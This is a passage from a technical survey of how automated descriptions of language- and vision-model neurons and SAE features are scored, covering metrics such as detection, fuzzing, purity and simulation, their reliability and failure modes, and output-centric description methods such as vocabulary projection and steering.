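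Precision depends heavily on the mix of activating and non-activating texts. Suppose the neuron fires on 0.1% of all texts and another 1% contain "stop" in some other use. In a test with 100 activating and 100 random non-activating texts, the broad description produces about one false positive, so its precision is 0.99. On ordinary text, it produces ten false positives for every true positive, so its precision is 0.09.

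A test can also miss that a description is too broad. In the usual test for vision neurons, people judge whether the top-activating images fit the description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. If a neuron responds to cats and dogs, "animal" passes as easily as "pet".

A detection score can mean different things in different papers. SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, uses the share of correct answers, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the judge ranks a random activating text above a random non-activating one. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both measures if the test is balanced, but a score of 0.8 on one is not equivalent to 0.8 on the other. Van der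 Ben and colleagues also found that scores shift with the choice of corpus and sample.

### Purity

Detection starts from the description and asks whether the feature fires where it should. Purity starts from the activations and asks whether the strongest ones belong to the described concept. In the version by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a judge reads texts from across the activation range and rates each one 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The program drops the texts rated 1 and ranks the rest by the feature's activation. The score is the average precision,

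AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of texts above the j-th activation threshold that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept texts that lie above it. This amounts to noting the precision each time the ranking reaches a concept text and averaging the results.

If six texts, ordered from strongest to weakest activation, have the ratings 2, 2, 0, 2, 0, 0, the precisions at the three concept texts are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the purity is their average, 0.92. If the order is 2, 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, the purity falls to (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/6)/3 ≈ 0.67. The second pattern is typical of a polysemantic feature whose description covers only one of its meanings. Unlike AUC, average precision has no fixed chance level. In a large sample, a random ranking scores about the share of texts that express the concept, so a purity of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance if half the texts express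 it.

Dropping the middle rating also removes the judge's least reliable answers. In a comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as the stronger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79% of those it rated 2, but on only 45% of those it rated 1.

### Text written from the description

The remaining approach asks a model to write text that fits the description and then runs the subject on it. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, call their version SASC (Summarize and Score). A helper model writes ten sentences related to the description and ten unrelated ones, and the score is

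(average activation on related text − average activation on unrelated text) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activation over an ordinary corpus. If the averages are 3.1 and 0.7 and σ is 1.5, the score is 1.6.

This test can catch descriptions that are too broad even when the corpus has few good counterexamples. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a feature for "under someone's belt" had been described as "belt". The description scored well on purity, but sentences about belts didn't activate the feature. Their own synthetic score, clarity, is |2q − 1|, where q is how often a text written to fit the description activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary text, as in the test of PRISM. If q is 90%, clarity is 0.8. One extreme activation can't dominate the score because it uses only the order of the activations. They take the ordinary texts from a corpus because a model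 told to avoid a topic may write unnaturally.

Text written from a description is weaker at exposing a description that is too narrow, since sentences about one of a neuron's meanings may all activate it and leave the others untested. The result also depends on what the model writing the text happens to produce. EleutherAI warns that if a neuron responds only to "don't stop" but is described as responding to "stop", the model might write only sentences with "don't stop" and miss the error.

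Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known topic such as mathematics. It recovered the right description 88% of the time, compared with 75% when they left out the scoring step. With strong noise added to the responses, it was right 68% of the time with scoring and 46% without. Descriptions with higher scores were also more often correct. These results are good evidence that the score helps choose between candidate descriptions, at least for units that respond to one simple topic.

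### Agreement with people and with each other

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions matched texts, and compared the ratings with five scores. They also compared the scores with each other on 800 descriptions. Two of the scores are alternatives that need little compute. The embedding score measures whether a small model places the activating texts closer to the description than the other texts, and the surprisal score measures whether the description makes the activating texts easier to predict. The table gives rank correlations.

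| Score | With human ratings | With simulation | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – | 0.44 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 | – |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

With only 81 descriptions, the differences between the top three could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that detection and fuzzing agree with people about as well as simulation does, and cost far less. None of them agrees well enough to replace a person's judgement of an individual feature.

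Human ratings are too expensive to be the standard test. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a budget of about $2.20 per description of a vision neuron covers three raters and 180 images, and the estimated correlation still has an expected error of 20–25%.

The evidence for the other scores is less direct. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons by hand and confirmed that layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which had the lowest purity of the four layers they tested, was highly polysemantic. Singh and colleagues found that SASC's descriptions of units in BERT scored 1.6σ on average, compared with 1.0σ for descriptions written by people. This comparison favours SASC because it selected its descriptions by the same score.

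Differences between a description's scores can help identify what is wrong with it. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, one feature was described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge recognised marked verbs such as "is", but 0.43 on detection because nearly every English sentence contains such a verb. The description names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature. Another feature's description, links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Telling a marked link from other marked text is easy, but the simulator had to identify which part of the link activates the feature.

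For a large set of features, running both detection and fuzzing is a sensible start, and synthetic text can help check descriptions that may be too broad. The dollar figures below, from Paulo and colleagues, are for 100,000 features with 100 texts each, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge or simulator.

| Score | Unit judged | Cost | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Each token, as a number | $3,600 in one pass, $18,700 token by token | Predicting where the strong activations fall |
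| Ablation | The model's output at each token | Simulation plus extra runs of the subject model | Predictions accurate enough, in size as well as place, to preserve the output |
| Detection | A whole text, yes or no | $588 | Naming the contexts in which the feature fires |
| Fuzzing | The marked tokens in a text, yes or no | $676 | Naming the tokens on which it fires |
| Purity | A whole text, rated 0 to 2 and ranked by activation | One rating per text | Covering everything that strongly activates the feature |
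| Synthetic text | A sentence written from the description | About 20 sentences to write and run per description | Being specific enough to produce activating text |

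## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

A score is only useful if it falls when the description gets worse. Since 2023, several groups have tested whether commonly used scores do this. They found that a high score is possible with a wrong description, and sometimes with no description at all, but most of these faults have practical fixes.

### Wrong descriptions with high scores

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) re-examined the highest-scoring descriptions from OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8 and built two sets of test sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence containing each one. For the second, they searched a large corpus for phrases that activated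 the neuron, and GPT-3.5 labelled each phrase as fitting the description or not.

Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. On average, about a third of the phrases that fit a description did not activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that activated it did not fit. The descriptions are still informative, since pairing them with random neurons from the same layer gave an F1 of zero. Among the 300, F1 was almost uncorrelated with the simulation score (−0.1), though this is less surprising given that all of them had scored between 0.8 and 1.

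One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on days only after the word "on", where it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to major ones. In at least 6 of the 100 descriptions that Huang and colleagues inspected by hand, the neuron also responded to the opposite of what was described. More often, it also fired on a second group of words unrelated to the description, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

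A small example from the same paper explains how such descriptions can score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The description correctly predicts the activations on "2000" in the top five. Unless one of these also mentions "2001", the mistake comes to light only if a random excerpt does. If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is

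1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p = 0.1%, the chance is 0.5%, so the wrong description would get a perfect score in about 199 out of 200 tests. A test that takes its phrases from the description would use "2000" and "2001" equally often and measure a precision of 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a general test of the formulas. They started with a neuron's correct concept and a set of labels marking the inputs that contain it. The missing-labels test deletes half of these labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false labels at random until the number of labels doubles, to imitate a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90%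 of neurons in every test.

Only five of the 18 metrics passed. The table covers the metrics closest to those in the previous section and gives the share of real neurons for which each metric's score fell.

| Metric | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
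| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |

The other three metrics that passed were cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. The precision-recall curve is calculated by using the description to rank the inputs. Purity, which ranks them by activation instead, corresponds to a metric that Oikarinen and colleagues considered borderline.

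Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 of a million texts and its description is perfect, so balanced accuracy and F1 are both 1. Doubling the number of positive labels adds 1,000 false positives among the 999,000 non-activating texts. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, whereas F1 falls to 0.67 because precision halves. F1 has this advantage only on the natural mix of texts. In a balanced detection test with random non-activating texts, both F1 and precision would hardly fall, so the choice of texts matters as much as the formula.

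Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons with known functions, such as the output units of image classifiers, and checked how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Ordinary correlation scored highest at 0.88, and top-and-random correlation scored 0.66, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0. This is good evidence for computing correlation on random text when the feature fires often enough to make that practical.

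### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues also used a form of activation patching to test whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its description. In one example, the model completes "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, patching its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

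Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, they mostly swapped groups of neurons rather than single ones. They chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered 27% of OpenAI's descriptions, and wrote two tasks for each, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. Within a layer or group of layers, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions tied them to the concept. They then swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on between two prompts, and counted how often the model gave the other prompt's answer.

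The neurons chosen by description did about as well as randomly chosen ones, except on numbers, where they did better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the concept's words in the test prompts did much better than both groups on all tasks. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The test can therefore detect neurons that carry a concept, and GPT-4's descriptions mostly failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

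These descriptions can still suggest what a neuron tends to respond to, but they are a poor guide to which neurons to edit. The result comes from neurons in one 2019 model and descriptions from 2023, so SAE features and newer explainers may do better.

### Repeating the test

Another question is whether a feature gets a similar score when someone repeats the test with a different but equally reasonable set-up. Van der Ben and colleagues tried this with about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They varied the following, one at a time:

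- the corpus (the Pile, a second web corpus called C4, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw, meaning which 10 of a feature's 100 strongest excerpts the program used
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording, using three paraphrases of each description
- the type of SAE, of which they compared three

The table shows what percentage of the variance they attributed to each. The first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

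| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

Many studies use these scores to compare types of SAE, but the type of SAE accounts for the least variance in nearly every row. If two papers report different scores for two types of SAE, it may well be because they used different text.

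Van der Ben and colleagues also measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within a feature across repetitions. It is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise, and they regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Detection was the most stable score overall. Its reliability was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus when only the explainer changed, and higher when only the wording changed. But its reliability was poor across draws (0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus) and across corpora (0.15 and 0.41).

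The reliability of fuzzing scores never rose above 0.35, and it was only 0.24 and 0.27 even when descriptions were reworded without changing their meaning. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. That conclusion calls for some caution, because fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged only 0.53 to 0.57 in their set-up, where guessing gives 0.5. With so little real difference between features, low reliability is almost inevitable, and a version of fuzzing that works better might also be more stable.

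The simulation results also need careful interpretation. On Pythia, the average score in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Each average covers more than 200 features, so chance differences between features should move it by only about 0.02. Something must have shifted the scores of whole draws at once. Changes in the descriptions don't seem to be responsible. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions and a detection score of 0.65, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The effect of draws may be smaller in other pipelines.

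Rankings matter more than averages to anyone who wants to pick out particular features. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. The top ten features by simulation, detection or purity in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as random lists would, or less. Differences between corpora are easier to justify than differences between draws, because a feature may really respond only to one kind of text. But that can't easily explain why the top ten by simulation score on the Pile and on C4, both general web text, overlapped less than random lists would.

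### High scores without a description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a simple rule can do if it ignores the description and uses only how the program built the test. Chen analysed the results of 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The activating examples were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak was on the ninth token. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same items given the description.

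The 0.979 score depends on marks that Chen reconstructed from the program's code, because Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked. If the marks on the non-activating examples were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. A second rule avoids most of this uncertainty because it only counts the marks. It scored 0.969, since non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

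Other pipelines have similar faults. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in non-activating examples, so a rule that exploits this can score 0.978. It also uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's examples and the test examples. For every feature Chen checked, the explainer's examples included 10 of the 50 test examples.

Simulation has a different weakness, which comes from top-and-random sampling. A simulator can score well by recognising which excerpts are active without knowing which tokens are. Suppose the activations are 0, 8, 2, 0 in one excerpt and 0, 0, 0, 0 in another. Predicting 1 for every token of the first and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.47. In general, the best possible score for such predictions is

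η = √(variance between excerpt averages / total variance)

with each excerpt weighted by its length. Here the two variances are 1.56 and 6.94. In OpenAI's published data, each neuron's five top excerpts come first in the list. Across 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity on those five and nowhere else scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the excerpts in this order, so it could not have used the rule.

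The language models may not have used these shortcuts. For three of the judges, Chen checked the 16 items per judge where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. The judges each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating examples and rejected all 5 non-activating ones, which suggests that they were not following the position of the mark. Whether they used the number of marks is less clear. A fuzzing score of 0.84 on such items should therefore not be taken alone as evidence that the description is any good.

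Chen then repaired the simulation test for 49 features, using new 64-token excerpts cut at random so that the peak could be anywhere. For each feature, half of the excerpts contained an activation and half were random text. The main simulator was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text. Chen also ran an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and declares no affiliation with or funding from TypeSafe AI.

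| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev with the right description | 0.331 |
| Jev with another feature's description | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the right description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with another feature's description | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average activation of each excerpt | 0.166 |

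Both models did far better with the right description than with a wrong one, so the descriptions contain real information and the simulators use it. Jev also beat every rule that ignores the description, and most of its score came from ranking tokens correctly within an excerpt. Llama's result is weaker because it did not clearly beat the rule that uses the best position for each feature. But that rule is a very demanding comparison, since it has to know the true activations.

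Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's excerpts and fell to 0.331 after the repair, although the two sets of excerpts also differed in length and in the share of random text. The order of the features changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. The old scores may therefore be too high but still useful for comparing features within one pipeline. Chen also worked out how to repair the fuzzing test but has not yet built or run the repaired version.

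### Networks that have learned nothing

A description can also be accurate and pass all these controls without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they described 100 features and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones.

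A random network still gives every occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and its layers preserve much of that information, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on one particular word. A description such as "the word 'however'" is easy to write and verify. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. This drop is also indirect evidence that the judge was not simply inferring the answer from the marks.

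A simple measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

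Other results are more favourable to the scores. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its scores. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their own smallest models, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Van der Ben and colleagues cite a similar warning from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs that do well on two other common measures, reconstruction error and sparsity, may still detect only a small subset of the true features.

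### A procedure for a defensible score

The following steps deal with most of these problems. They apply to detection, fuzzing and simulation unless stated otherwise.

1. **Use natural windows.** Cut the test excerpts at random positions, and keep them separate from the ones the explainer sees. If the SAE's training data had a beginning-of-text token, include it when computing activations. When Chen left it out, the median correlation with Neuronpedia's stored activations was 0.08, compared with 0.98 when it was there. For fuzzing, give each non-activating excerpt the same mark positions as a randomly chosen activating excerpt of the same length. A rule that looks only at the marks then has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5.
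2. **Add near-miss negatives.** Have a model list phrases that fit the description, as Huang and colleagues did, and run them through the subject to see which fail to activate the feature. Also change one word in activating sentences, for example "minor" to "major". If the feature still fires, the description may be too narrow. Report these results separately from those on random text, because adding hard cases changes the mix and therefore the score.
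3. **Shuffle the descriptions.** Score each feature again with a description that belongs to another feature from the same layer. If the score hardly changes, it doesn't depend on the description.
4. **Find the best score without a description.** For fuzzing, try rules based on the position and number of marks. For simulation, try predicting activity at one fixed position, and compute η for the excerpts. Publish the best of these results next to the real score. A simulator that scores below η may still be reading the description, but the combined correlation can't establish this, so report the correlation within excerpts as well.
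5. **Repeat the draw.** Select new examples, write new descriptions and score them, preferably five times. Report the average, the intraclass correlation and the overlap between the top features. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest treating a reliability below 0.5, or an overlap less than twice what chance would give, as a warning. Their five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 model calls and six hours. State the corpus, the sampling method and the explainer too, since others can't compare their scores without them.
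6. **Compare with a random network** if the claim is that the features reflect what the model learned. Train an SAE of the same size on a copy with random weights, put its features through the same test, and report the entropy of both sets along with their scores.

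## Describing what a neuron does to the model's output

A description written from activating text describes when a neuron fires, but not what its firing changes. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or add one to a running count of sentences. A neuron with either effect would have the same top excerpts, so the explainer would write the same description and the simulator would give it the same high score.

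A feature sometimes activates on the same topic that it makes the model write about. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) cites a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and, when turned up, made the model talk about the bridge. Often, though, what activates a feature or neuron differs from its effect on the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its description is that it activates on the word "is" in text about state capitals. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. Rescaling the neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples, so "say a capital" describes its role better.

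### Projection and amplification

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to describe the effect. The simpler one, VocabProj, uses only weights. If a neuron has activation a and output weights v, and u_t is the unembedding matrix's vector for token t, the neuron directly changes that token's logit by

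a · (v · u_t)

apart from the effect of a final normalisation step. Suppose v is (2, −1) and the vectors for "war", "peace" and "table" are (1.5, −0.5), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The dot products are 3.5, −3 and 0, so at an activation of 2 the neuron adds 7 to the logit of "war", subtracts 6 from "peace" and leaves "table" alone. VocabProj computes this product for the whole vocabulary and gives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to an explainer, which writes a description. For an SAE feature, v is the feature's direction in the dictionary.

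The other method, TokenChange, runs the model:

1. Run it on 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each and record the logits at every position.
2. Run it again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value.
3. Average the change in each token's logit over all positions, and give the explainer the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

VocabProj takes one matrix multiplication per feature. In Llama 3.1 8B this is about half a billion multiplications, roughly a fifteenth of the work of processing one token. TokenChange takes little compute for a single feature but a lot for a whole dictionary, because it repeats step 2 for each feature. For the 131,000 features of the Gemma SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, it would process about 134 million tokens. They collected activating examples for all the features at once from 10 million tokens.

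### How the descriptions compare

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. A description fails if its SAE feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, so pass rates can fall well below 50%.

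For the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the program holds the feature at four different strengths, two of them negative. The program sets each strength so that it changes the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. It repeats the process with two random features, and a judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, a choice it would get right 33% of the time by guessing.

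The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the output test. Most figures have a margin of error of two or three points.

| Features | Top examples | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three, evidence pooled | All three, descriptions joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAE | 57 / 49 | 50 / 57 | 45 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 58 / 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 50 / 35 | 21 / 37 | 22 / 40 | 56 / 49 | 32 / 50 |
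| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAE | 30 / 72 | 18 / 64 | 21 / 72 | 36 / 71 | 29 / 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 56 / 50 | 20 / 48 | 25 / 53 | 63 / 52 | 39 / 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 86 / 37 | 71 / 46 | 74 / 44 | 86 / 42 | 85 / 45 |

Top examples did better than every other single method on all the input tests. On the output test, VocabProj and TokenChange did better less consistently than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest. For Llama's residual-stream features, top examples did better than VocabProj and as well as TokenChange, and on GPT-2 small no single method clearly led.

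Combining the methods helped with SAE features, adding about ten points to the best single-method score on each test for Gemma's residual-stream features. Pooling the evidence before writing one description scored higher on the input test, while joining three finished descriptions scored higher on the output test. For Llama's neurons, no combination beat the best single method. The descriptions by Choi and colleagues, each the best of 25 candidates, scored highest on the input test, at 90%, and VocabProj scored highest on the output test.

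The neuron scores are still low. If the judge guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the right texts, a score of 37% means that it recognised them for about 5% of neurons, and 46% means about 19%. Top-example descriptions of these neurons therefore give almost no information about the neurons' effect on the output, which agrees with the swapping experiments by Huang and colleagues.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared top-example and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma features. The two were similar for 41 features, and for 23 the VocabProj description was a more general version of the top-example one. For another 23, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on business and social rivalry, as in "bidding war" and "culture wars", and promotes the word "war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. These figures probably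 overstate the agreement, because the comparison used only descriptions that had passed both tests.

Output descriptions can also suggest inputs that might activate features that never fired on the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the output tokens and descriptions of 1,850 such features, and activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features. They made about 1,600 attempts per feature, so some may have fired by chance, and a replication should try the same number of random-token prompts for comparison.

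### Steering and verification in vision models

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, apply amplification to models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They give the encoder a blank white image, add an SAE feature's direction at every position of one layer, and prompt the language model to describe the image. This takes one run per feature and requires no image dataset. A hybrid version adds the same direction when the input is the five images that activate the feature most.

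The descriptions were tested by generating images from them and computing the AUC, which here is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The figures are for a middle layer of each encoder, with heatmaps on the top images showing where the feature was active.

| Model | Steering on a blank image | Top five images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
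| Gemma 3 27B | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering alone is clearly worse, although its scores rose as Ferrando and colleagues moved from a language model with 4 billion parameters to ones with 12 and 27 billion. But it avoids a common mistake that explainers make with top images, which is to mention the bird when a feature responds to branches and most of its top images show a bird on a branch. Of the 300 Gemma features on which steering and top images differed most in how well the description matched the active region, 125 were described as a background by steering and as an animal by the heatmap version. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced this number to 23, so masking removes most of the error without any steering.

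Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, keep the top images but check each description before accepting it:

1. **Select.** Keep a neuron only if the 99th percentile of its activations is at least ten times the median, and take its top 20 images.
2. **Hypothesise.** Crop the images to the active region, group similar crops, and use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose the two best concepts for each group from a fixed list.
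3. **Verify.** Generate new images of each concept and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. Discard concepts that score below the average.

One neuron in the image classifier ResNet-18 had two candidate concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron activated on 26% of the images generated for the first concept and 98% of those generated for the second, so only "curly dense coat" remained.

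On ResNet-50, the final concepts activated their neurons on 86% of generated images, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that uses the same concept list, and 51% for a method in which language models write the descriptions. Much of this lead comes from averaging only over the concepts that pass the verification step. Without that step, the figure is 73%, still a clear improvement. On satellite photographs, which image generators imitate badly, the full method scored 75% and CLIP-Dissect 43%.

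This verification procedure changes the input, not the neuron, so it confirms what activates the neuron but not how the neuron affects the model's output. Ji and colleagues tested that effect separately in a few cases. Removing a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly reduced the classifier's accuracy on cats and their relatives.

### Which description to use

For predicting when a feature will fire, for example to flag certain texts, the description should come from activating examples. Steering forces the feature on in texts where it would normally be inactive, so the description should mainly cover the feature's effect on the output. Amplifying a "war" feature, for example, could put "war" into a recipe. Removing or editing a feature changes the output only where the feature is active, so deleting the "war" feature would leave the recipe unchanged. Anyone removing or editing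 a feature therefore needs descriptions of both what activates it and how it affects the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure how suitable a feature is for steering. They amplify it strongly on the prompt "In my experience," and find the most likely next token among the 20 that its vocabulary projection ranks highest. The feature's output score is

(1 − r/V) · p

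where p is that token's probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary, minus the same quantity without steering. A corresponding input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among the same 20.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it either had no useful effect or made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A "hair" feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between scored low on both.

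Arad and colleagues report that, after dropping features with low output scores, SAE steering scores two to three times higher on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, than the benchmark's published SAE results. Against their own unfiltered runs, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The filter also removes any concept whose feature scores too low. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The output score is still a sensible check before steering, and it takes little compute. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

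### Where output descriptions fail

Vocabulary projection covers only the direct path from a neuron to the logits. In early layers, much of a neuron's effect passes through later layers and often reaches other positions. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neuron in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to the correct next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that their VocabProj descriptions did worse on the output test in early layers.

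Arora and colleagues instead estimate a neuron's contribution to a logit on a particular prompt by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the logit changes with it. If the activation is 2 and the logit of "Austin" rises by 0.3 per unit, the contribution is 0.6. They tested descriptions based on these contributions on eight groups of neurons that help the model answer the Dallas question. A simulator used the descriptions to predict the contributions, with an average correlation of 0.81 when a language model wrote the descriptions and 0.65 when a human expert did. The language model had 20 attempts per group, and all eight groups come from one circuit.

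A projection can also look meaningful by accident, since even a random vector has 50 highest-scoring tokens. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) keep only tokens with extreme scores, which for GPT-2 means at least four standard deviations from the mean. If the scores followed a normal distribution, one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would still pass at the upper end by chance. They warn that output tokens can be noisy and that their method cannot validate them. Features that track something other than words, such as position in the text, may have no suitable tokens.

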